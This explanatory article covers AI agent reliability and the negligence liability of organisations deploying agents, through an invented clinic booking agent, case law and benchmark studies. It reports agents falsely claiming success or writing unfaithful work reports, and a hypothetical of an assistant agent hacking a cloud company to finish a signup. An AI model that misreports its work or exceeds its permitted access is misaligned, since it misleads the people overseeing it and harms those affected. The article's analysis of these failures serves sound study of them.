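# What Organisations Deploying AI Agents Should Know About Reliability, and When They Are Liable for Harm

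## AI agents, deployers and the meaning of reliability

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans steps and acts through tools, such as editing a database, with limited human involvement. Organisations now let agents change bookings, move money and edit records, and agents sometimes make mistakes while reporting that they did the task correctly. When this harms someone, a court may have to decide what the organisation knew, or ought to have known, about how its agent behaves. Answering that question involves both engineering, to measure whether the agent is dependable, and law, chiefly the law of negligence, under which those who carelessly cause harm must pay for it.

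### From answers to actions

A chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. If a chatbot wrongly tells a receptionist that a patient has no appointment on Tuesday, the receptionist can still check the diary. An agent with access to the diary can act on the same mistake and change the diary before anyone checks it. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, describes language models as "copilots" that produce content on request and agents as "autopilots" that act on a user's behalf. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and a working group of lawyers, makes the same distinction.

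In a typical agent, a language model plans the steps and ordinary software carries them out. *OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 420 simulated office tasks. In one, an employee asks the agent to set an out-of-office message on the main email account of whoever heads the design department. The agent has to look up the department, find its head, list that person's accounts and then change the right one. Each step depends on the result of the one before, so if the agent identifies the wrong person as head, it may carry out the remaining steps perfectly and still change the wrong person's account.

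Some organisations have staff approve each step an agent takes, while others only look at the result. IMDA treats that difference as part of what autonomy means. The less people see, the later they can step in. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises the report as finding that greater autonomy in agents makes it harder for humans to intervene before a failure does damage.

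A clinic group uses an agent to answer patients and to book, move and cancel their appointments. The agent handles 20,000 requests a month. The clinic group and its figures are invented, but the arrangement is fairly ordinary. In November 2026, Amazon's cloud business announced that its Connect Health service could manage routine patient calls by itself, including outside office hours (Kayser, 2026, *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*). The Amazon director who announced it said that, according to health systems, routine matters such as booking account for up to 60% of patient calls.

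### Who controls what

The clinic group is the deployer, the organisation that puts an agent to work for its own purposes. It probably built very little of the agent. A developer trained the model, and a system provider built the agent from that model and a set of tools, then sold it to the clinic group. The tools may come from another company. Users give the agent its instructions. Its actions also affect third parties, who never dealt with it.

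The table follows IMDA's account of what each party can and cannot control, with the clinic's cast filled in.

| Party | In the clinic example | Controls | Does not control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trained the underlying model | Training and its data, safety tests, built-in limits, stated uses | How customers adapt the model and what people ask of it |
| Tool supplier | The company behind the link to the appointment diary | How the tool works, who has access to it, its security | When the agent calls the tool, and in what context |
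| System provider | The company that sells the booking agent | The agent's standing instructions, sequence of steps, choice of tools, features for human approval | How the clinic group uses the agent and the quality of the data it supplies |
| Deployer | The clinic group | The choice of task, permissions to read, write or delete, human oversight, monitoring | Design flaws in the system it bought, outages of other companies' tools |
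| User | The patient who calls | What to ask for, whether to rely on the reply | System design, outages |
| Third party | Another patient, whose slot the agent gives away | Very little, beyond challenging the outcome or seeking a remedy | Everything the other parties decide |

These are rough types, and IMDA warns against treating them as strict legal definitions. Its own working list has nine, because it lists separately the platforms on which people build agents and the companies that supply or run the software coordinating long workflows. One organisation can also fill several roles. A clinic group that builds its booking agent in-house is its own system provider, so it controls and has to answer for much more.

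Responsibility is hard to assign because the party that controls the model isn't the one that knows how it will be used. The developer can change how the model behaves but has little idea where it will end up, while the clinic group knows that some appointments are urgent but can't retrain the model. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, describes a general "many hands" problem, in which so many companies contribute to an agent that an injured person may struggle to show whose conduct caused the harm.

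Interface argues that liability should follow control, and so should shift from users to developers as agents become more autonomous. The members of IMDA's working group disagreed about how much responsibility developers should bear. Some thought that developers should be responsible mainly for general risks, since nobody training a general-purpose model can anticipate every use, and that deployers should deal with the risks of the particular job. Others replied that developers have the most control over the model and so should do more before it reaches deployers.

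Interface's argument seems strongest for an individual who only talks to an agent. It is weaker for the clinic group, which had no say in how the model was trained but chose the agent's job. Unless the product came with fixed settings, the group also chose whether the agent could cancel a cardiology appointment without asking anyone.

### The confident wrong action

A heart patient contacts the clinic group to move an urgent follow-up. The agent cancels the existing appointment, does not book a new one and reports the request as completed. The patient suffers an injury before anyone notices the error.

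A confident wrong action is a harmful or mistaken action that an agent takes without signalling doubt, often while reporting success. The closest thing researchers have measured is what Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls "false success", where an agent claims to have finished a task but the database shows otherwise. In one of Advani's examples, an airline's agent tells a customer that it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the database has no record of either. The two ideas overlap but differ. For example, an agent that deletes the wrong appointment and truthfully reports deleting that appointment has taken a confident wrong action, even though its report matches the database.

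Advani examined published runs of a customer-service benchmark in which software simulates the customer and a program checks the final state of the records. Agents failed in 1,288 of 5,826 runs on the airline and retail tasks. In 601 of those failures, just under half of them and about a tenth of all runs, the agent's closing message claimed success. Advani labelled the messages by matching phrases, a crude method, though human readers agreed with about nine in ten of the labels they checked. Across all runs, including telecom tasks, the share of failures that agents reported as successes ranged from 13% for one model to 79% for another. Newer models have since replaced those Advani studied, so a clinic group buying an agent today may not see these exact rates, but it should expect the rate to depend heavily on the model.

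Something similar happens in real work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports that coding agents had written about their own work for software developers, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). Some of the unsupported claims may have been true, but the agents' records did not establish them. In one case, a user had complained of missing database tables. The agent added code to create them and said the tables would now exist, but the code discarded every instruction for creating a table because each began with a comment. The user relied on the agent's claim and discovered the problem only after restarting the server and seeing the same errors.

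If the booking agent refuses the patient's request, passes it to a receptionist, or crashes halfway with an error message, the delay could still harm a heart patient. But the patient or the staff can see that the job is unfinished, so they have a reason to act, whereas a false report of completion takes away the prompt to check. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, go further and count it as reliable behaviour when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and hands the matter to a person.

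An attack by an outsider is also a separate matter, because it involves another wrongdoer and raises questions about computer security. For example, someone might trick the agent into cancelling appointments by hiding instructions in a message it reads. *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes hostile inputs and tampered models from harmful actions that a model takes without any hostile input. The clinic group's agent went wrong while handling an ordinary request, with no attack involved.

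### Why average success is not reliability

Suppose the clinic group had checked and found that its agent handles 99 of every 100 requests correctly. The agent would still make 200 mistakes a month, and the clinic group couldn't tell from the average which requests it had handled wrongly.

Two AI agents that handle appointments for a group of clinics might both score 99%, yet fail in different ways. If all of the first agent's mistakes are on requests involving two clinics at once, staff can take those requests themselves and leave the rest to the agent. The second agent's mistakes might be unpredictable, affecting a routine eye test one day and a cardiac follow-up the next. The clinic group could accept the first agent much more easily than the second. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument against judging agents by average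 success, and adds that an average also counts trivial and disastrous errors equally. For example, a badly formatted confirmation and a cancelled heart appointment each count as one failure.

Reliability means how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely an agent behaves, as distinct from how often it succeeds on average. For the clinic group, a consistent agent would do the same thing if the same request came in again tomorrow. A robust one would cope if the patient said "push back" instead of "move", or if the diary software were slow to respond. A predictable one would give some warning when it was likely to be wrong, and safety concerns how bad its mistakes are. Rabanser and colleagues have turned each of these properties into measurements, but the distinction between reliability and average success doesn't depend on any particular formula.

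An agent that never failed would be reliable in every sense that matters here, but even a very accurate agent makes many mistakes when it handles enough tasks. At 99.9% accuracy, the clinic group would still have 20 mistakes a month, and it would still need to know where they occur.

Pan and colleagues draw on traditional engineering, where a reliability claim concerns an intended function, over a stated period, under stated conditions. Calling the booking agent "reliable" therefore means little until the clinic group has defined failure, including whether a cancellation with no replacement counts if the patient rings back and gets a new slot. The group also has to specify which requests the claim covers and what evidence supports it. That evidence can go out of date, since a change to the model, the instructions or the diary software can alter the agent's behaviour. Pan and colleagues recommend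 retesting the affected parts after every such change.

How reliable an agent needs to be depends on how its output is used. If a receptionist approves each change before it takes effect, they can catch some of the agent's mistakes. Without that check, the mistakes take effect and become the clinic's. This is why Rabanser and colleagues say that an agent that succeeds nine times in ten and fails unpredictably the rest of the time may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. A supplier could honestly quote the same success rate for both uses.

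### The patient's claim

The injured patient's most obvious legal route is negligence. IMDA's paper concentrates on Singapore law but notes that the elements are much the same across common-law countries, the family of legal systems that descend from English law. There are four:

- Duty: the defendant owed the claimant a duty to take reasonable care.
- Breach: the defendant's conduct fell below the standard that reasonable care required.
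- Causation: the breach caused the claimant's harm.
- Recoverable harm: the claimant can prove the loss, and it is of a kind that the law compensates.

The patient can't sue the agent, because it is not a legal person. The patient has to identify a person or organisation, and something they did or failed to do. Showing that the agent made a mistake does not prove that the clinic group was careless, just as a failed brake does not prove that the driver neglected the car. The case depends heavily on foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable clinic group would have anticipated harm of this kind. The clinic group may begin its defence by citing a high average success rate, and the patient will want to know which results made up that average.

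The cancelled appointment raises three questions. What should the clinic group have known about its agent before the patient called? What evidence could it have obtained at the time, at a reasonable cost, to find this out? And does the clinic group, one of the agent's suppliers, or the patient pay for the injury?

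## What negligence law expects a deployer to know

The clinic group could be liable to the heart patient even if nobody there knew the booking agent might cancel an appointment without making a new one. A court would also ask whether the group should have found out. That depends on how likely and how serious the harm looked before the patient called, and on what a reasonable clinic group would have done to learn more.

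### Actual and constructive knowledge

An organisation has actual knowledge of a risk when somebody in it has learned of it. Suppose two receptionists noticed in March that patients were arriving for appointments the agent had cancelled. Courts generally attribute to an organisation what its staff learn while doing their jobs, so the clinic group would probably count as knowing about the problem, even if the receptionists never told the managers who bought the agent.

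Constructive knowledge is what the law treats an organisation as knowing because reasonable inquiry would have revealed it. The American case *Anjou v Boston Elevated Railway* (1911) shows how courts infer it. A passenger slipped on a banana peel at a station. She couldn't show that any employee had seen the peel, but witnesses described it as dry, gritty and black, so a jury could conclude that it had lain there long enough for the staff to find it. If the peel had been fresh, the railway could have argued convincingly that someone might have dropped it only a minute earlier.

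The same reasoning applies to the booking agent. If the agent had been leaving patients without appointments for three months while reporting success, the evidence would have been in the diary, and a clinic group that never checked the agent's reports against the diary would struggle to plead ignorance. The group would have a much better defence if an overnight update from the supplier had introduced the fault and the patient called at nine the next morning, though the patient might ask why the group let updates go live unchecked.

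How thoroughly an organisation has to check an agent depends on what could go wrong. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law that the American Law Institute publishes and courts often follow, defines negligence in section 3 as failing to take reasonable care under all the circumstances. The main factors are the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity and the burden of precautions. Testing is a precaution, so these factors also determine how much testing a deployer should do. An afternoon of testing might be enough for an agent that only tells callers the opening hours, but it wouldn't be enough for one that can cancel cardiology appointments.

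*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) explains that American courts focus on what the defendant knew or should have known when it acted, to keep hindsight out. English courts do the same. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two hospital patients were paralysed after spinal injections in 1947, because disinfectant had seeped into the anaesthetic through invisible cracks in its glass containers. The claims failed because the profession didn't know of that danger in 1947, and Lord Justice Denning warned against looking at the accident "with 1954 spectacles". A hospital that made the same mistake after the danger became known could not have relied on that defence.

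A deployer should know more about agents' failures as knowledge of them spreads. Researchers had documented agents' false reports of success by 2026, so a clinic group that bought its agent late that year would find it harder to claim they were a surprise than one that bought in 2024. Courts probably wouldn't expect a clinic manager to read computer science papers, but they might well expect the manager to ask the supplier how often the agent wrongly reports success, and to check a sample of its reports against the diary.

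### Special skill and the informed deployer

Section 12 of the Restatement adds that if a defendant has skills or knowledge beyond those of most people, the court takes them into account. This adjustment can only raise the standard of care. A clinic group isn't held to a lower standard for having no technical staff, because it could hire someone to assess the agent or decide not to use one. But a group with its own data scientists has to use what they know, and any clinic group understands better than a software company how dangerous a missed cardiac follow-up can be.

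Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, similarly argues that deployers owe more care the better informed they are about an agent. Going further than current law, he thinks courts should judge a deployer's choice to rely on an agent by a standard close to strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness) if the deployer understood the agent's limits and chose freely. He would apply a less demanding standard for complicated systems that nobody can fully understand before using them.

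Because a clinic group owes more care once testing reveals a fault, it may prefer not to test. Constructive knowledge removes most of that incentive, since a court treats the group as knowing whatever a reasonable test would have shown, whether or not it ran one. Some incentive remains, because a group that tests more thoroughly than the law requires may find an obscure fault that it then has to deal with, while a competitor that did only the reasonable minimum can truthfully say that reasonable testing would not have revealed it.

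### When everyone else does the same

The clinic group might argue that it checked its agent as carefully as other clinic groups check theirs. This is relevant evidence but not a complete defence. The leading case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges up the American east coast when two of the barges sank in a gale. Radio stations had broadcast storm warnings, but neither tug had a working receiver. Most tug owners didn't supply one. Judge Learned Hand, writing for the federal appeals court in New York, held the tugs' owners liable. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but said a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Receivers were cheap and dependable, and their value to a tug at sea was obvious.

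Industry custom is evidence of what people in the trade find practical, so falling below it hurts a deployer more than meeting it helps. If most clinic groups check their agent's reports against the diary every night, a group that doesn't will have trouble explaining why. If none of them do, the group can cite that in its defence, but the patient can reply that the check costs little and the danger is obvious. Abungu applies the same rule to developers who say that everyone builds opaque models, citing later American cases in which courts refused to treat industry custom as conclusive. There may not yet be a settled custom for AI agents, and surveys of agents in use are the main evidence on whether there is one.

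Doctors get more protection from following customary practice than tug owners do. Under *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), an English doctor isn't negligent for following a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. The House of Lords added an exception in *Bolitho* (1997) for practices that don't stand up to logical analysis. The *Bolam* rule seems a poor fit for the clinic group's choice of booking software, because that is an administrative decision and not a clinical judgement.

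Under English law, a healthcare provider can be liable when careless administration harms a patient. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), an emergency department receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait up to four or five hours, when a nurse would have seen him within about thirty minutes. He went home, collapsed and suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held the hospital trust liable, judging the receptionist by the standard of a competent and well-informed person doing that job. *Darnley* did not involve AI, but an agent that tells a heart patient "your appointment has been moved" when it hasn't gives similarly misleading information. The agent can't itself be negligent, so the patient would have to show that people at the clinic group were careless in relying on it.

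### What kind of harm must be foreseeable?

Whether harm from an AI agent was "foreseeable" depends on how specifically one has to describe it, because nearly everyone can foresee that an agent will sometimes make a mistake, but hardly anyone can foresee exactly which mistake it will make or when. IMDA separates three levels of description.

| What the defendant could foresee | Where it matters | In the clinic example |
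|---|---|---|
| That some harm may occur | Whether the defendant owed a duty of care | A booking agent's mistakes could hurt a patient |
| The type of harm | Which losses the claimant can recover | Delayed heart care could cause physical injury |
| The manner in which the harm occurs | Usually nowhere | The agent cancels, doesn't rebook and reports success |

In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords established that the way harm happens usually doesn't need to be foreseeable. Post Office workers in Edinburgh had gone for a tea break, leaving an open manhole covered by a tent and surrounded by paraffin lamps. Two boys, aged eight and ten, went in to explore. A lamp fell into the hole, its paraffin vaporised and exploded, and the younger boy was badly burned. The Lords allowed his claim because anybody could have predicted that a child playing with an unattended paraffin lamp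 might get burned, even if nobody would have predicted an explosion.

IMDA's working group applied the same idea to a company's trading agent that loses other people's money by stealing from their accounts. Some members thought the theft might change only the manner of the harm, because the company should have foreseen that a trading agent could lose people money, for example by trading badly, even if it never imagined theft. The heart patient's case is easier. A clinic group can foresee that patients will get hurt if they miss urgent appointments, without knowing why an agent might fail to rebook them.

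The line between type and manner isn't always clear, as IMDA acknowledges. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a worker let a cover slip into a bath of molten chemical. A splash might foreseeably have burned someone, but none did. Instead, the heat broke down the cover, and a minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned a man standing nearby. The Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different danger that nobody at the time had reason to suspect, and rejected his claim. If an agent did something very strange, the defendant would cite *Doughty* and the claimant would cite *Hughes*.

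In American law, a claim can also fail at proximate cause, the stage at which a jury decides whether the injury is too remote from the carelessness. Abungu lists several ways this can happen, including when the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events. An American clinic group that lost the argument about the type of harm could therefore still argue that the harm happened in an unexpected way, although an agent leaving a task unfinished is not very surprising.

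### The dispute over unpredictable agents

Some scholars think that an agent's unpredictability makes negligence hard to prove. Yavar Bathaee asks how a court could expect a reasonable person to foresee what a system will do if the people who built it can't. Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland add that nobody can tell which tests or safety measures would be enough without being able to forecast how an AI might fail. Abungu summarises these arguments but disagrees with them.

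The second argument leaves out precautions that work whatever the cause of the failure. A nightly list of appointments cancelled but not rebooked would have included the heart patient's, whether the agent had misread the request or lost its connection to the diary. The clinic group can draw up that list without understanding the agent. Bathaee's question is harder to answer when an agent causes a type of harm that nobody associated with its job, because nobody had a reason to look for it.

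Herbosch answers the sceptics by arguing that negligence requires only the type of harm to be foreseeable. He says today's systems do limited tasks whose dangers are easy to name, such as a diagnostic tool misreading a scan or a self-driving car hitting something. He concedes that more general systems might cause a type of harm nobody could anticipate.

That concession matters more now than when he made it. IMDA describes agents that can operate a whole computer much as a person would, and such an agent could cause many kinds of harm. The deployer can narrow the range by limiting what the agent can access. If the booking agent's only tool is the diary, it can do harm only through the diary or what it tells patients, however general the underlying model is. Herbosch's argument therefore works well for narrow deployments but less well for an agent with a browser, a company credit card and a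 vague instruction.

IMDA's working group disagreed about who would be liable if an agent caused a truly unforeseeable type of harm. Some members thought that nobody might be, so policymakers would have to decide whether the victim should bear the loss. Others replied that everyone already knows agents behave unexpectedly, so anyone who builds, deploys or uses one might be treated as having foreseen and accepted that risk, particularly since someone often chooses how autonomous the agent is.

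Taken literally, the reply would stop foreseeability from limiting liability. A defendant who foresaw only that something unforeseen might happen would count as having foreseen everything, and negligence would in effect become strict liability. The working group ran into this problem with a hypothetical case in which Alice asks her personal assistant agent to sign her up for a popular class. When the agent can't open the document holding her details, it hacks the cloud company that stores the document. Members noted that agents were well known to behave in surprising ways, but thought foreseeability would remain a problem unless someone could identify a more specific type of harm.

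A narrower version of the reply is much more convincing. An organisation that knows its agent fails unpredictably also knows that it can't rely on spotting dangerous requests in advance, which is a reason to limit the agent's permissions or check its results. The agent's unpredictability therefore helps to show that the clinic group was careless in letting it handle urgent appointments without such limits or checks, but the type of harm still limits what the group has to pay for.

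Abungu wants to change the law, but only for personal injury claims against developers. He argues that opacity and autonomy are design choices, not natural properties of AI. Developers chose complex models because they perform better than models people can interpret, and chose to let them operate autonomously. He concludes that a developer shouldn't escape liability by pointing to unpredictability that it built in.

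Abungu's proposal concerns duty, which a judge decides, not a jury. American states approach duty differently. Oregon's courts in effect presume one. Iowa and Nebraska presume one too, but let policy reasons override the presumption, and Abungu would confine those reasons to extraordinary cases, such as threats to national security. In New York, by his account, courts look closely at the facts of each case, so a judge may throw out a claim before any jury hears it. He wants such courts to treat any personal injury from the misuse, misalignment (pursuit of aims its makers didn't intend) or malfunction of an autonomous agent as foreseeable when they decide duty. Juries would still decide whether the developer had been careless and whether the injury was too remote.

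In one of Abungu's examples, which is close to the clinic's, a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly gives a heart patient's surgery a low priority, and the patient dies. Under the strictest approach, the family would have to show that the developer could have foreseen this particular scheduling error, while under Abungu's they would only have to show that the death fell within the broad category.

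The argument from choice is weak where Abungu says that developers could have used simpler, more transparent models, such as decision trees. A decision tree can't discuss a change of appointment with an anxious patient, and often the realistic alternative to an opaque agent is a receptionist or an online form. Under the proposal, a developer could also still tell the jury, at the proximate cause stage, that the chain of events was unexpected. Abungu thinks that juries treat both sides fairly at that stage and that the worst obstacle is a judge dismissing the case early. He may be right, but the dispute about unpredictability would then move to a later stage of the case.

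The reform would change little in the heart patient's claim against the clinic group, because healthcare providers already owe their patients a duty of care. The reasoning behind the reform is more useful here, because the clinic group itself chose to let an opaque model cancel appointments unsupervised.

### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

English courts have decided few cases about harm from AI. To reduce the uncertainty, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and academics under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, coordinated a legal statement on unintended harm caused by AI. The final version came out on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). Its main conclusion is that existing law can be applied to such harm. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) quotes the taskforce as seeing "no conceptual reason"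 why negligence law can't apply to AI failures.

The statement doesn't bind any court, but it will probably carry weight, because courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities (Whittaker, *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*).

Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's view that a developer, a deployer or both would very probably be liable for harm from an AI's autonomous acts, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The taskforce adds that much depends on what the AI can and can't do, how autonomous it is, and how closely someone supervised it or should have done. Freshfields reports that careless users and developers of narrowly targeted applications are more likely to be liable for foreseeable harm than developers of general-purpose models. This suggests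 that the clinic group and its system provider face a greater risk of liability than the company that trained the model.

The exception refers to the kind of act, whereas *Hughes* refers to the type of harm. Freshfields places the passage under intervening causes, where a court asks whether some later event broke the link between the defendant's carelessness and the injury. A deployer could try to use this wording to make the manner of the harm relevant again, by describing the act as narrowly as possible. It could call the act "cancelling a cardiology follow-up after misreading an ambiguous message", which sounds unforeseeable, instead of "getting a booking wrong".

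The taskforce's definition of AI as "a technology that is autonomous" counts against the narrow reading. CMS's *UKJT consultation* reports that, in the consultation draft, this phrase was meant to cover an unpredictable relationship between input and output. If AI is unpredictable by definition, the exception can't apply every time an agent does something unexpected, or it would excuse nearly everything. A booking agent that mishandles a booking seems to fall well outside the exception.

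The statement is more specific about professionals. Their duty of reasonable skill and care extends to their use of AI, and using AI doesn't lower the standard they have to meet. According to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), a professional could be negligent by failing to investigate a system properly before adopting it, to understand its limitations, or to ensure that it has been tested enough to show that it suits the task. Poor human oversight, hiding the use of AI from clients and failing to protect their confidential information could also amount to negligence.

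This list doesn't automatically apply to a clinic group's choice of booking software, but it is a good guide to what a careful buyer would do. It also emphasises the particular task. The clinic group wouldn't learn much about how well the software handles urgent follow-ups from a supplier's tests on hotel reservations.

Professionals can also be negligent for not using AI. The taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who doesn't use a highly effective system for spotting tumours that is available at a reasonable cost. The reasoning is the same as in *The T.J. Hooper*, where the missing equipment was a radio. The test is whether a competent member of the profession would have used the system, so the argument is strongest where AI clearly improves on what people can do alone, and would be difficult to make against a clinic that still books its heart patients by telephone.

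The statement does identify one weakness in the existing law. The Law Gazette reported that "liability gaps" may emerge where claimants can't prove what caused an autonomous system's decision. A patient may be able to show that the clinic group should have known about a fault, but not that the fault caused the cancelled appointment.

### Why financial loss is harder to recover

The heart patient has a large advantage over many other people whom an agent might harm, because the injury is physical. Negligence law is much less generous to people who lose only money. Herbosch cites the Restatement's volume on economic harm for the American rule that there is no general duty to avoid causing purely financial loss.

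*Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972) shows how the English rule works. Contractors digging up a road cut the power cable to a steel factory. The factory had to remove a batch of half-melted metal from its furnace to prevent further damage. The Court of Appeal awarded it the fall in that metal's value and the profit it would have made on the batch. The factory also lost the profit on four more batches that it couldn't melt while the power was off. The court refused to compensate it for those, because that loss wasn't caused by damage to its property.

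One reason for the rule is that financial losses spread. A power cut may injure a few people, but it costs every business on the street money, and then their customers and suppliers. People can also protect themselves against financial loss by contract more easily than they can protect their bodies. Abungu also cites two moral arguments. Christian Witting points out that a bodily injury is personal and irredeemable, while a company can calculate and absorb a financial loss. Gregory Keating argues that physical harm is special because it takes away a person's ability to act.

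If the cancelled appointment leads to a heart attack, the patient can claim for lost earnings and the cost of care, since those losses follow from the injury. Another patient, who takes an unpaid morning off for an eye test that the agent has secretly cancelled, has lost only money and would normally need a contract with the clinic to claim. English and American courts do allow some claims for purely financial loss where the defendant took on responsibility for the claimant's finances, or gave careless information on which the claimant reasonably relied. Singapore's courts instead adopted a single test of duty for every kind of loss in *Spandeck Engineering* (2007), though the contractor's claim in that case failed.

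The rule matters most for agents that handle money. Suppose a company's payment agent pays the wrong supplier and reports that all invoices are settled. The supplier who should have been paid can sue under its contract. Its staff and subcontractors, who may go unpaid as a result, have no contract with the company and usually can't sue it for negligence either, even if their losses were easy to foresee.

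## Benchmark experiments on agent reliability

Much of what a deployer could learn about agents before an accident comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a method of marking them, that researchers use to compare models. In one called τ-bench ("tau-bench"), the agent handles customer service for an airline. A second model plays a customer who wants, for example, to change a booking, and the agent can look up and edit records in a simulated database. At the end, a program compares the database with the correct result and marks the task right or wrong. The agent's score is the share of tasks it got right.

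This is close to the booking agent's job, so it is more informative for the clinic group than a test of general knowledge. But most agent benchmarks report one figure from a single run of each task in a fixed setting. Rabanser and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from such a figure whether the agent would succeed at the same task tomorrow, or if the customer worded the request differently.

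### Success on repeated attempts

Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of handling any one request correctly, and a mistake on one request doesn't make a mistake on the next more or less likely. Its chance of handling five requests in a row correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If five heart patients a day ask to move a follow-up, the agent will get at least one request wrong on about four days in ten. At 99% accuracy, the agent is more likely than not to make a mistake within 69 requests. The clinic group's agent, which handles 20,000 requests a month, would get through that many in about two and a half hours.

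Researchers use two similarly named measures of success over repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. With five attempts, the 90% agent has a pass@k above 99.99% and a pass^k of 59%. Pass@k suits a programmer who wants the best of five drafts. The clinic group can't discard failed attempts at moving a patient's appointment, so pass^k is much closer to what it needs to know. It should also be wary of sales demonstrations, since an agent that gets one request in ten wrong will usually handle five requests without a mistake.

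In practice, an agent's mistakes are often correlated. If an agent can't read the cardiology department's diary, five requests for cardiology appointments will all fail, while five requests for eye tests may all succeed. A deployer therefore needs to know whether an agent keeps failing at the same tasks or fails at different ones each time.

Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, measure this with a score they call outcome consistency. They run each task several times and calculate p̂ₜ, the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at task t. For T tasks, the score is:

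$$C_{\text{out}}=\frac{(2\hat{p}_1-1)^2+(2\hat{p}_2-1)^2+\cdots+(2\hat{p}_T-1)^2}{T}$$

The formula starts from p(1 − p), the variance of an outcome that can only be success or failure, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. The variance is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². A task therefore scores 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if exactly half the runs succeed. The agent's overall score is the average across tasks.

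Two agents can have the same 80% success rate but different outcome consistency. A steady agent always succeeds on the same 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest. Where it succeeds, p̂ is 1 and the task scores (2 × 1 − 1)² = 1. Where it fails, p̂ is 0 and the task scores (2 × 0 − 1)² = 1. Its outcome consistency is therefore 1. An erratic agent succeeds on 80% of its attempts at every task, so p̂ is always 0.8 and each task scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. Its outcome consistency is therefore 0.36.

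If the clinic group tried each task once, both agents would succeed about 80% of the time, and the group couldn't tell them apart. Running each task several times would show how the agents differ and which requests the steady agent shouldn't be given.

An agent that fails at everything has perfect consistency, so the consistency score means little without the success rate. Using only five runs also makes erratic agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with a true 80% chance on every task would get some tasks right five times out of five by luck, and would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36. An earlier preprint misstated the calculation. The final version corrects it, so deployers should avoid quoting consistency figures from coverage of the preprint.

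### How the Princeton study worked

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid 2026. They used the airline tasks from τ-bench and the 165 tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that browse the web, handle files and reason through several steps. They ran every task five times. Temperature controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words, and they set it to zero where possible. The remaining variation came from causes a deployer can't easily remove, such as how busy the model company's servers were.

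To make conditions harder, the researchers then had a model rewrite each instruction in five ways that kept its meaning. They gave tools a 20% chance of failing, through faults such as rejected logins. They also renamed fields and changed the format of the data that the tools returned. They used all these runs to calculate twelve measures, grouped under four dimensions.

| Dimension | What the researchers measured | A poor result at the clinic |
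|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs end the same way, follow the same steps and cost about the same | The agent moves an appointment correctly on Monday but only cancels it when it gets the same request on Tuesday |
| Robustness | How much accuracy the agent keeps when wording, tools or data formats change | The agent understands "move my appointment" but not "I can't make Thursday" |
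| Predictability | Whether the confidence that the agent states after a task matches its results | The agent is as confident about its wrong bookings as about its right ones |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks set rules, and how serious the breaches are | The agent changes an appointment without checking who is calling |

The robustness scores are ratios. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks normally and on 60% when the tasks are reworded scores 60/80, or 0.75. A score of 1 means only that the change made the agent no worse, so an agent that fails most tasks can still score 1.

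The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations, with each violation's severity scored as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with the other dimensions would hide rare disasters. The safety score can also hide them, since an agent that commits the most serious kind of violation in 1% of runs scores 0.99, the same as one that commits the mildest kind in 4% of runs. A clinic group would want to see frequency and severity separately, and the study reports both.

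### What the study found

Across models released over 24 months, overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose quickly. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA. The researchers suggest this may be because the airline tasks are more structured, which leaves fewer ways to go wrong. If they are right, an organisation that gives its agent a narrow job can expect larger reliability gains from newer models than one that wants a general assistant, though the two benchmarks differ in other ways too.

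Outcome consistency was low for all the models, meaning that an agent that could solve a task often failed at it on another run. Smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways and don't always use the same one. A clinic group that pays for a more capable model may therefore get better results on average, but not more consistent ones.

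Agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. Order wouldn't matter much for looking up facts, but it matters a great deal for moving an appointment. If the agent books the new slot before cancelling the old one, a failure between the two steps leaves the patient with two appointments, whereas cancelling first would leave them with none. An agent that varies the order could therefore pass a trial and still leave a heart patient without a follow-up.

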